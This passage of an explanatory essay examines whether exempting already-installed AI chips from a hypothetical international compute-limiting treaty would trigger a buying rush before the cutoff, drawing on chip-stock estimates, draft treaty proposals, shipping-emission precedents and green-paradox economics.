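# Grandfathering installed AI chips: would an exemption set off a rush to build before the cutoff?

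## AI chips, compute agreements and the dates that matter

Grandfathering means exempting, wholly or partly, what existed before a given date from a new rule. A city that tightens its building code, for instance, usually lets old houses stand as they are. An international agreement to limit computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same question about hardware, since companies and governments already own millions of the chips it would restrict. Negotiators could exempt every chip installed by a cutoff date. That would spare owners a loss and probably make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give anyone who expects the agreement a reason to buy and install more chips before the cutoff.

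People disagree about whether that reason is strong enough to set off a rush. No AI agreement with such a clause is known to be in force, so most of the evidence comes from the economics of climate policy, the bans on ozone-depleting refrigerants, and the orders chip buyers placed ahead of export controls.

### Chips, clusters and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model; running the finished model is called inference. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Newer chips do several times as much work, so a bare count of chips says little about capacity, and analysts convert to H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research institute that follows trends in AI, the conversion takes the peak number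 of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. For a mixed stock with n chips of each type i, and a peak rate r for each type, the capacity is

$$C = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{r_i}{r_{\mathrm{H100}}}$$

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

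An exemption stated as a number of chips would favour whoever bought the newest model. Epoch AI's findings page, *AI chips*, puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips had grown by about 65 percent in one quarter, but the capacity had doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Using H100-equivalents removes most of that distortion, but they are based on specification sheets, and real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. An index that includes both shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

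A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one task. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a handful can run it afterwards. In Epoch AI's data, the largest data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the largest had a capacity of 300,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the release to 8 January 2026 and adds that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice New York City's consumption. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, gives a higher figure from Epoch, 20.2 million "frontier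 AI chips". This figure may also be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch usually states its world totals in that unit and the number would fit. If so, Broadcom's shipments in one quarter of 2026 came to a tenth of the recorded stock, and both totals are already well below what exists today.

Epoch's numbers are estimates, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. It makes no explicit deduction for retired chips. It also aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, some of which are not yet running. That difference matters little for most purposes, but it would matter under an exemption for "installed" chips, because chips still crated in a warehouse might not qualify.

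Only a few firms design and make AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority, measured by capacity. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory onward, and that governments could halt production if they had to. The same bottlenecks would limit how fast anyone could stockpile chips before a cutoff. The main caveat is that China is building its own supply chain, though US officials judge it to be years behind.

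### Why the proposals aim at hardware

A trained model is a file, and the leading openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a state could delete a dangerous model and still have no way to convince its rivals that every copy was gone. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects, they come from a few factories, and most of the world's capacity sits in relatively few large buildings. The regime he describes would therefore prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and allow new chips to go only to those data centres. It would still permit people to use existing AI systems.

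Proposals of this kind treat a chip differently depending on when it was made. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. The proposals bring new chips under control by tracking them at the factory, and most existing chips by having owners declare them when the agreement begins. Inspectors then have to search for any chips the owners left out. Both papers rate tracking new production as much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less hardware.

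A rush before the cutoff would then do harm in two ways, by enlarging the exempt stock and by putting more chips into circulation before anyone had begun to track them.

Limits on hardware become less effective as software improves. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. That range is too wide for precise planning, but even the low end matters. At a factor of 3, a cluster of 100,000 exempt chips could, a year after the cutoff, train what would have taken 300,000 chips at the cutoff. His regime includes restrictions on research for this reason. Without them, an exemption that looked modest when the agreement was signed would allow more capable systems to be trained every year, and buyers who understood this would value exempt chips more highly.

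### One agreement, seven dates

Discussions of a "deadline" often conflate several dates. The table below lists the dates for a hypothetical agreement, in months from the first credible sign that it is coming. The anticipation window is the time from that sign to the cutoff date, during which a purchase can still earn an exemption.

| Month | Event | Anticipation window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First credible signal: two large powers say they intend to limit AI chips | Opens |
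| 6 | Talks open | Open |
| 14 | Announcement: negotiators publish the terms, including the cutoff date | Open |
| 18 | Cutoff date: chips installed by this day count as existing | Closes |
| 22 | Signature | Closed |
| 28 | Entry into force | Closed |
| 31 | Inventory: each party hands over a formal list of its chips and their locations | Closed |

The window lasts 18 months, and nobody outside the talks sees the terms until month 14. If a chip takes six months to get from order to working installation, then to meet the cutoff companies would have to order by month 12, two months before the announcement. A company that waited for the published text would be too late, and the gains would go to buyers who had guessed correctly or had contacts among the negotiators. If the terms instead exempted chips *ordered* by month 18, the announcement would set off a four-month rush to sign contracts.

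Moving the cutoff changes the length of the window more than moving any other date. The window grows to 28 months if the cutoff is set at entry into force and shrinks to six if it is set at the opening of talks. In the second case, buyers would learn in month 14 that the cutoff had passed eight months earlier. A cutoff set before the rule becomes public is called a retroactive baseline.

A second gap runs from the cutoff in month 18 to the inventory in month 31. Inspectors can count the chips they find at the inventory, but they must rely on invoices, shipping papers and power bills to establish which ones were there 13 months earlier. A party that wanted a larger allowance would have more than a year to install chips after the cutoff and backdate them.

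Month 0, the first credible signal, is the hardest of the seven dates to determine because it is a matter of opinion, while every other event leaves a document. A well-connected chip buyer may take a signal seriously in spring that a foreign competitor dismisses until autumn, and historians may later choose a speech that nobody noticed at the time.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty limits the number of AI chips that a country or company may own, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced negotiations on one. In late September, however, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one says "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name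 for AI. The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would carry the dialogue forward and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. In the most concrete result, Bessent said a day later, both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved in the decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The written statements released after the talks do not mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would draw up "joint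 guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two leaders may return to the subject in mid-December, when both are to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

Other moves point away from a shared limit. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Two rival groups have also formed. Pax Silica is a non-binding American-led declaration on supply chains with 26 signatories. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, has 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. An effective limit on chips would have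 to include the leading states of both groups.

Pressure for binding AI rules in the United States has grown since the summer, but the rules are still voluntary. They rest on an accord that Trump and the heads of the large AI companies signed in September. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects the Democrats to try for more when they take control of Congress next year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he followed it with an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Under the outline, models would undergo independent safety tests, the government could block unsafe ones, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90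 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His proposals would govern what companies do with models rather than how many chips they own.

Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres earlier in 2026, and he plans to reintroduce a separate bill in January that would ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump wants more data centres built in the United States, so a moratorium has poor prospects for now. If one did advance, its drafters would have to decide which half-finished buildings count as existing, and developers would have a reason to start construction early.

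All this probably falls before month 0 on the imaginary timeline. The "joint guardrails" remark might later look like the first signal of a limit, but a company ordering chips this month can learn almost nothing from it about whether a limit will come, let alone which chips would be exempt.

Even a small chance of an agreement exempting existing AI chips can make them worth more to a buyer today. If a company sees a 10 percent chance of such an agreement, and believes that each exempt chip would then earn an extra $20,000 because new ones would be scarce, the prospect adds $2,000 to what a chip is worth to it now. That is a small incentive, since AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At a probability of 60 percent, the added value would be $12,000, which is a serious reason to order early. A company that expected the agreement to shut down old and new chips alike would instead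 buy fewer.

Governments may have a different motive for buying chips early. Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide prohibition "might preemptively stockpile compute" to keep AI capabilities that nobody monitors. This differs from the rush that an exemption would cause, in which companies would buy chips to get them on the official list by the cutoff date. A government building a secret reserve would need to keep its chips off that list, and would have much the same reason to buy early if the agreement exempted nothing.

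## What exactly an exemption for installed chips would cover

Suppose a company is running 10,000 H100s on the cutoff date of an agreement that bans running such chips without a licence. Under grandfathering, the company could keep running them until they wore out. Negotiators could also treat the chips in other ways, and each would give buyers a different reason to hurry.

A transition period would let the company keep using its chips for a fixed time, perhaps two years, after which they would fall under the rule like any others. With compensation, the company would switch the chips off at once and governments would pay for the loss. An amnesty covers things that were already unlawful, whereas grandfathering protects purchases that broke no rule at the time. Under an amnesty, a company that had bought smuggled chips could declare them without punishment, though it might still have to give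 them up.

A quota based on past holdings belongs to the owner rather than to the chips. The company would receive an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents and could use it for newer hardware as its H100s wore out. Economists often call this grandfathering too, because governments that set up emissions trading gave polluters free permits in proportion to their past emissions. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of an annotated draft treaty on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence. If a fifth of the company's chips failed or were retired each year, an exemption for the chips themselves would cover about 5,100 after three years and 3,300 after five, while the quota would stay at 10,000.

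### Keeping, using, selling and replacing

An exemption can cover only some of an owner's rights. The right to possess a chip is worth little without the right to use it, since a chip that nobody may switch on earns nothing unless the rule changes. The value of the right to use it depends on which uses are permitted. An exemption for inference would let a company keep serving customers with its existing models, while an exemption for training would let it build new ones. Better software could more than make up for chips that wore out. Even at Barnett's lowest estimate of software progress, a threefold gain each year, a cluster that lost a fifth of its chips in a year could still train a model that would have needed 2.4 times the cluster's original capacity at the cutoff.

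Whether chips stay exempt after a sale affects who buys early. If they do, a trader with no interest in AI could install chips before the cutoff and sell them to a developer afterwards. Cancelling the exemption on sale would discourage this, but the trader could instead rent out the chips or sell the subsidiary that owns them. The rule would therefore have to cover rentals and changes of ownership to have much effect.

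The right to replace chips matters most in the long run. Letting owners replace every chip that fails effectively gives them a quota of chips, and the computing power of that quota grows if the replacements can be newer models.

### Hard cases for the word "installed"

A treaty could exempt only chips installed by the cutoff date, or also those delivered or ordered by then. The table shows how some awkward cases would probably be decided if the treaty included no further detail.

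| Situation on the cutoff date | "Installed" | "Delivered" | "Ordered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crated in the owner's warehouse | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| In transit | Not exempt | Depends on the sales contract | Exempt |
| Ordered and paid for, but not yet made | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| In racks at a half-built data centre, without power | Disputed | Exempt | Exempt |
| Board fitted later to replace a failed one | Disputed | Not exempt | Disputed |
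| Smuggled and running | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Chips often sit in warehouses because they arrive before there is power to run them. Excluding these chips from the exemption would push owners to install them in any available rack before the deadline, while including them would reward companies that bought more than they could use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power between uses. The published accounts would have a line for idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work, and is 7 percent of the total in one of the paper's examples. A treaty could likewise list uninstalled chips separately, so that declaring them would not automatically exempt them.

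If an exemption depends on ownership, whether it covers chips in transit would depend on the sales contract. Ownership may pass to the buyer when the chips leave the factory, when the carrier takes them or when they arrive, so two identical crates on one aircraft could have different legal status. Negotiators could avoid the problem by requiring chips to be at a named address on the cutoff date, which an inspector can check more easily than a contract.

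An exemption for chips ordered before the cutoff is the easiest to exploit. A buyer who can cancel without penalty loses almost nothing by ordering ten times what it needs. Requiring full payment would make over-ordering more expensive, but factories might still spend years after the cutoff making exempt chips.

A half-built data centre may hold no chips, yet its developer can argue that the building is worthless without them. The same problem arises with power plants under US air pollution law, where federal rules treat a plant as having "commenced" construction once its owner has begun a continuous programme of building or signed a binding contract for one. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, also made an allowance for facilities under construction. Doing the same for data centres would mean exempting chips that had not yet been manufactured.

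If negotiators forbid owners from replacing failed boards, a large cluster will start shrinking in its first week. Allowing replacement freely would let an owner report a chip as broken, collect a new one and then repair the original. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would prevent this by counting a broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. An agreement could allow one replacement of the same model for each certificate.

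A smuggled chip would qualify under any of the three words unless the exemption also required a lawful purchase. That condition would stop smugglers from benefiting, but it would also give them a reason to hide their chips. An amnesty could bring some of those chips onto the list, provided it covered only chips bought before anyone expected an amnesty.

### The keels of 2015

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had to choose a similar test when it tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides from ship engines. Its Tier III standard lowered the limit for large, slow-running engines from 14.4 to 3.4 grams per kilowatt-hour. The standard applies to ships "constructed" on or after 1 January 2016 when they operate in designated coastal areas, the first of which were around North America and in the US Caribbean.

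Under IMO rules, a ship counts as constructed once the yard has laid its keel or reached a similar stage. A similar stage means that the yard has begun to build an identifiable ship and has assembled at least 50 tonnes of it, or 1 percent of its structural mass if that is less. A large container ship contains tens of thousands of tonnes of steel, so a yard could assemble a single block in December 2015, leave it standing, and deliver the ship years later with the older type of engine.

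Some owners seem to have done this. The shipping press reported a burst of keel-laying in 2015, and port authorities and regulators in California later cited early keels as one reason Tier III ships were slow to appear there. It is harder to say how many of those keels the rule brought forward, because tanker and container ship orders were strong that year anyway. A new code on hull strength applied to tankers and bulk carriers contracted from July 2015, which gave their owners a separate reason to sign early.

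The IMO used a tighter test in 2024, when it extended the engine standard to the Norwegian Sea. The standard covers a ship if the owner signed the building contract on or after 1 March 2026 or, where no contract exists, if the yard laid the keel on or after 1 September 2026. It also covers every ship delivered on or after 1 March 2030, whatever its earlier dates. An early contract or keel therefore gives an owner at most four years after the contract cutoff to take delivery of an exempt ship.

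The lesson applies more to data centres than to chips. A keel block costs little compared with a ship, but chips are usually the largest single expense in an AI data centre, so a company that must have them installed to qualify has to spend most of the money. But if the exemption covered buildings under construction, a developer could pour foundations on several sites and decide later which to finish. Negotiators who wanted to protect genuine projects could copy the IMO's final delivery date.

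The engine rules also let an owner who replaces an old engine with an identical one keep the old standard, while a different engine normally has to meet the newer standard. This is close to the same-model rule for failed boards.

### Reasons to exempt, and reasons not to

Governments exempt existing equipment partly because its owners are organised and can block a rule, while the people who will build the next plant may not yet know they will do so. This would matter even more for AI chips, because a few companies own much of the world's capacity and governments would need their cooperation to find and monitor it. Owners can also argue that they invested under the existing law, often with borrowed money, and that a state which changes the rules after the purchase will find it harder to attract investment later. A sudden shutdown would also hurt customers who had no part in the decision, such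 as hospitals, banks and software firms that depend on AI services.

These arguments support exemptions of different scope. Keeping current services running requires only permission to run existing models. Owners' reliance on earlier law might justify compensation just as well as an exemption. The need to win the owners' support could justify almost any exemption, including one that allows training, if they were powerful enough to insist on it.

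The main objection comes from research on vintage-differentiated regulation, the economists' term for rules that are stricter for new equipment than for old. In a 2006 review of such rules, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins accepts that controls are often cheaper to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. But he argues that by making new plants more expensive, these rules encourage owners to keep old, dirty ones, which slows the replacement of equipment, raises the cost of protecting the environment and can even increase pollution for a time.

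The evidence is stronger for the delay than for the extra pollution. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied American electric utilities under rules that applied mainly to new plants. They estimated that the rules raised the average age of generating equipment by about three years, but found no clear increase in emissions. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) examined a provision that took away an old coal plant's exemption if its owner made a major modification. When the government began to enforce the provision more strictly, owners of the plants most at risk cut investment in them, but fuel efficiency and emissions did not detectably change.

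Part of the objection is reversed for AI chips. Keeping old power stations running longer works against the aim of the rule because they usually pollute more per unit of electricity than new ones. But an old AI chip does less computation than a new one, so if the agreement aims to limit total computing power, owners who keep their H100s running instead of buying newer chips are roughly serving that aim.

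Old chips are harder for inspectors to monitor. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on the same draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, describes the security mechanisms in current chips as limited. It cites estimates by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that chipmakers would need two to five years to develop on-chip controls able to resist a competent state worried about being caught. It suggests that adding controls to existing chips might take only one or two years if authorities were already tracking those chips. Until the controls were in place, a large stock of exempt chips would need inspectors on site.

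The other objection is that an exemption would give chip owners a windfall. The earlier example assumed that each exempt chip would earn an extra $20,000 once new ones were restricted. Across the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026, this scarcity premium would total $300 billion, most of it going to the companies whose spending had created the need for a limit. The figure is only illustrative, and an exemption limited to inference would produce a smaller premium than one that included training. But the premium would also make it worthwhile to rush to build before the cutoff, so an exemption generous enough to win the owners' consent would also increase the number of chips the agreement has to deal with.

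### What existing chips would face under current proposals

None of the main AI proposals would exempt a chip from controls simply because someone had installed it by a certain date. They mostly let owners keep their chips but restrict what they can use them for.

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would put every concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty on the book's website uses the same threshold and defines a covered cluster as any set of AI chips above it, including chips that are merely in the same place. A pallet of H100s in a warehouse would therefore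 count even if nobody had installed them.

Governments would have 120 days from entry into force to gather these clusters and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice. If inspectors could not determine what a cluster was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

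New chips would go to declared sites under the same conditions, and sales within member countries would normally get approval. The same rules would thus apply to a chip bought a year before the treaty and one bought a year after it, which removes most of the reason to hurry. Some reason remains for sets of chips below the threshold, which could stay outside monitored sites, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for people combining them. According to the commentary, though, 16 H100s would need about two years to carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the point above which the treaty bans training.

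The MIRI plan does treat old and new *models* differently. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI, including some models that exceed the proposed training limit. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Under the website draft, any further training of a model that predates the treaty would face a limit ten times lower. A developer who expected these terms would want to finish its largest training runs before they took effect, and might buy or rent chips early to do so. Grandfathering models could therefore cause a rush for hardware, even though older chips would get no special treatment.

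The "hardwired pause" comes closer to a date-based rule for chips. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run approved models efficiently but are of little practical use for training. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in their op-ed *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English, that the older chips would be phased out once production of the new type has ramped up. They also suggest internationally governed "preserves" where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared research.

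In the meantime, owners would have to register their existing chips and accept checks that they were not training new models, as Fithian explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The length of this transition period of limited use would depend on how fast factories could change over, so a buyer today could not know whether a training-capable chip would have two more years of permitted work or six. Existing chips would become scarce and valuable for inference if the changeover were slow, but if it were quick, late buyers would have to retire their hardware before it had recovered its cost.

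Dean and Larsen would let companies own chips but limit how they use them. In their illustration, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent, while 51 percent serves customers. This research allowance doesn't depend on when the chips were bought, but it grows with the size of the fleet. A company with a million chips could use 200,000 for such research, and one with two million could use 400,000. Companies would therefore have a reason to keep buying both before and after the limit began. If the total included idle racks, a company could raise its research allowance by buying chips it never switched on.

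AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a simpler option that would temporarily require companies to use all their computing power for inference. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor. Its hardware rules go further than limiting use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip buyers and data centres would have to register, owners would need permission to resell, and either government could eventually halt the chips. Phones and home computers would matter much less, since Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and home computers in the world.

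| Proposal | Existing chips | Permitted use | Effect of the purchase date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | Owners keep them; larger clusters go under monitoring | Existing models and limited training | None for monitored chips |
| Hardwired pause (Eichengreen and colleagues) | Owners register them, then phase them out | Inference, with possible research preserves | Older chips can train; new ones cannot |
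| Dean and Larsen | Owners keep them | A limited share for research on more capable AI | None |
| AI Futures Project, first option | Owners keep them | Inference only, for a time | None |
| *Plan A* | Owners register them and need permission to resell | No frontier research during the pause | None stated |

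## The green paradox and how much of it applies to chips

Climate economics has the most developed theory of how a limit could backfire before it starts. The green paradox is the claim that announcing a future climate policy can raise emissions before the policy takes effect. Hans-Werner Sinn, then president of the Ifo Institute in Munich, named the idea in 2008. Peter Sinclair had made a related argument in 1992, in an article on carbon taxes whose title began "High does nothing and rising is worse".

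### Why a fuel owner would hurry

Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, starts from the fact that oil, coal and gas are already in the ground. A carmaker who expects weak demand next year can make fewer cars, but the owner of an oil field has a fixed amount to sell and mainly chooses when to sell it.

The owner can leave the oil in the ground and hope for a higher price, or sell it now and invest the money. Selling now is better if the price, net of costs, will rise more slowly than the interest rate, and waiting is better if it will rise faster. When every owner makes this comparison, the market settles where the price net of costs rises at the rate of interest. Economists call this the Hotelling rule, after Harold Hotelling's 1931 article.

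The argument then depends on a policy that lowers owners' future earnings, as a rising carbon tax or subsidies for solar power would. Sinn treats a feared coup in an oil state the same way, because the owner could lose the field. Owners who expect such a loss sell more now, which lowers the current price and leads people to burn more fuel.

A small example shows the size of the shift. Suppose owners hold 100 units of fuel that cost nothing to extract, and can sell them in two periods ten years apart. Money earns 50 percent between the periods, or about 4 percent a year. In each period buyers take x units at a price of 150 − x. If the government charges a tax τ per unit, owners are indifferent between selling now and selling later when

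$$p_2 - \tau_2 = 1.5\,(p_1 - \tau_1)$$

| Tax now | Tax later | Sold now | Sold later | Price to buyers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| 0 | 25 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 20 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 66 | 34 | 84 |

Without any tax, owners sell 70 units now at 80 and 30 units later at 120. Suppose the government announces a tax of 25 per unit on later sales only. If owners kept to their plan, they would get 95 after tax for a unit sold later, which is worth only 63 today, while a unit sold now would still bring in 80. They therefore bring sales forward until a unit is worth the same to them in either period, which happens when they sell 80 units now and 20 later. The tax raises early emissions by a seventh before it takes effect.

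The other rows illustrate Sinn's general rule about the price wedge, which is the amount by which a policy cuts the owner's price before owners adjust. Owners sell sooner if the present value of the wedge grows over time and later if it shrinks. A tax that rises from 20 to 30 grows at the interest rate, so it doesn't change when owners sell. A flat tax of 20 costs an owner less in present value the longer he waits, so he sells later.

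A government could therefore avoid the paradox by starting with a high tax and letting it rise slowly or not at all. Sinn doubts that any government could stick to this, since later politicians can raise the tax and owners will expect them to. He concludes that only a binding worldwide limit on quantities would work reliably. But *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity* (Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf, 2008) models a cap on carbon emissions that is announced some time before it takes effect, and finds that emissions rise in between. The mix of fuels could also get dirtier. Gas gives more energy than coal for each tonne of carbon, so if gas is scarce it makes sense to save it for the years under the cap and burn coal first. A treaty on AI chips would also be a quantity limit with a waiting period, so Sinn's preferred remedy would not prevent a rush before the cutoff.

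### A faster start and a smaller total

Early emissions can rise even if a policy succeeds overall. *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy* (van der Werf and Di Maria, 2011), a survey of the theory, uses the economist Reyer Gerlagh's distinction between a weak and a strong version of the paradox. In the weak version emissions rise at first, and in the strong version the total damage from climate change, discounted to the present, rises too.

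In the example above, the announced tax moved 10 units from later to now and left the total at 100, so the strong version holds if a unit burned early does more discounted damage than one burned late. But real deposits differ in cost, and a tax can make the most expensive ones unprofitable to extract. Suppose 20 of the 100 units cost 111 each to extract. Without a tax, owners still sell 70 now and 30 later, because the later price of 120 covers the cost. With the announced tax of 25, they sell 76 now and 14 later, and leave 10 in the ground. Early emissions rise by 6 and later emissions fall by 16, so the strong version holds only if an early unit does more than about 2.7 times the discounted damage of a late one.

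Van der Werf and Di Maria consider the model with rising extraction costs more realistic. In its continuous-time form, with a clean substitute available at a fixed price, any carbon tax leaves some fuel unburned, and early emissions rise only if the tax grows distinctly faster than the interest rate. They also point out that none of the studies of announced policies they reviewed modelled how the social cost of carbon changes over time. These studies therefore support the weak version but leave the strong one open. Sinn is less reassured by lower total emissions, because he thinks postponing emissions may matter as much as avoiding them.

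### Saving ahead of a tax

In *Announcing climate policy*, Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2012) show that a green paradox can arise without a fixed stock of fuel. Their model assumes that fossil fuel is available in any quantity at a constant cost, which is roughly true of coal, so nobody has a limited deposit to sell off before a carbon tax begins. When the government announces the tax in advance, households expect energy to cost more and their incomes to fall. They prefer to spread the loss over time, so they consume less and save more before the tax starts. Their savings pay for machines and buildings that use energy as soon as they start running, so fossil fuel use rises before the tax begins.

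The 2010 working-paper version gives the mathematics. Output per person depends on capital k and energy x,

$$y = \phi\,k^{\alpha}x^{\gamma}$$

and at a fuel price ζ firms use energy up to

$$x = \left(\frac{\phi\,\gamma\,k^{\alpha}}{\zeta}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

so more capital always means more energy. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.05, which are plausible values chosen here for illustration, a capital stock 10 percent larger raises energy use by about 3 percent.

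Households do not have to react this way. Dearer energy will also make capital less productive after the tax begins, which is a reason to save less. The desire for steady consumption wins as long as

$$v\,\sigma < 1$$

where v is the share of income that comes from capital and σ measures how willing households are to move consumption between years. With a capital share of 0.3 and a σ of 0.5 the product is 0.15, far below the limit, and Smulders and colleagues argue that the condition holds for any realistic values. They also let the starting date be uncertain, with the same chance of the tax arriving in every year, and fossil fuel use still rises while households wait.

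Two features of the model limit how far this result applies to chips. The capital in the model is general, so a machine bought before the tax remains useful after it, whereas a coal-fired power station might not. The effect also works through the savings of a whole economy, which build up over years, so the 18-month anticipation window in the earlier timeline would leave little time for it.

### Agreements that governments see coming

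States, like private investors, respond to an expected treaty, and they often have plenty of time to do so. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in late 1997, but it didn't enter into force until 2005, and its first commitment period began in 2008. *Anticipated International Environmental Agreements* (Açıkgöz and Benchekroun 2016; journal version 2017) studies how countries behave while they wait for an agreement.

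The model has two periods and several identical countries that all suffer from the same accumulating pollution. In the first period, each country acts in its own interest. In the second, an agreement binds all of them, as they know from the start. The simplest agreement sets a fixed cap on each country's emissions.

The table shows one case of their quadratic model, with two countries, no discounting and no natural decay of pollution. Each country's benefit from emitting E is E − E²/2, and its damage from a total stock P is P²/8. The table gives emissions per country, in hundredths.

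| Expected cap | Emissions now | Emissions later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 53 | 94 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 30 | 42.5 | 30 | 72.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A mild cap lowers emissions before it takes effect, while a strict one raises them, because a cap has two opposing effects. Without an agreement, a country has a reason to pollute early, since leaving a larger stock of pollution leads its neighbours to emit less later. A fixed cap removes that reason, because the neighbours' later emissions no longer depend on the stock. But a strict cap also makes the later stock smaller, so an extra unit emitted today does less harm. At a cap of 30, the second effect is stronger.

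Açıkgöz and Benchekroun find similar ambiguity for other designs. If the agreement cuts each country's emissions by a small fixed amount from what they would otherwise have been, emissions beforehand rise, though a large enough cut can lower them. For a small percentage cut, the direction depends on how quickly the benefit of emitting tails off. An agreement to do whatever is jointly best in the second period raised early emissions or left them unchanged in both standard cases solved in the paper. Under all four designs, long-run pollution was still no higher than it would have been without an agreement, so in this model anticipation can offset part of a treaty's environmental benefit but cannot make the long-run outcome worse than having no treaty.

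The early-mover incentive could easily be reversed for AI. A government that sees a rival accumulate chips will probably want more of its own. Buying early would then provoke others to buy later, which is a reason to hold back, and a fixed ceiling would remove that reason. No published model seems to cover this case, so the claim rests on a guess about how rivals behave. It suggests that a ceiling on chips would be less likely to restrain buying before it takes effect than a mild pollution cap would be to restrain emissions.

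### What markets did before real rules

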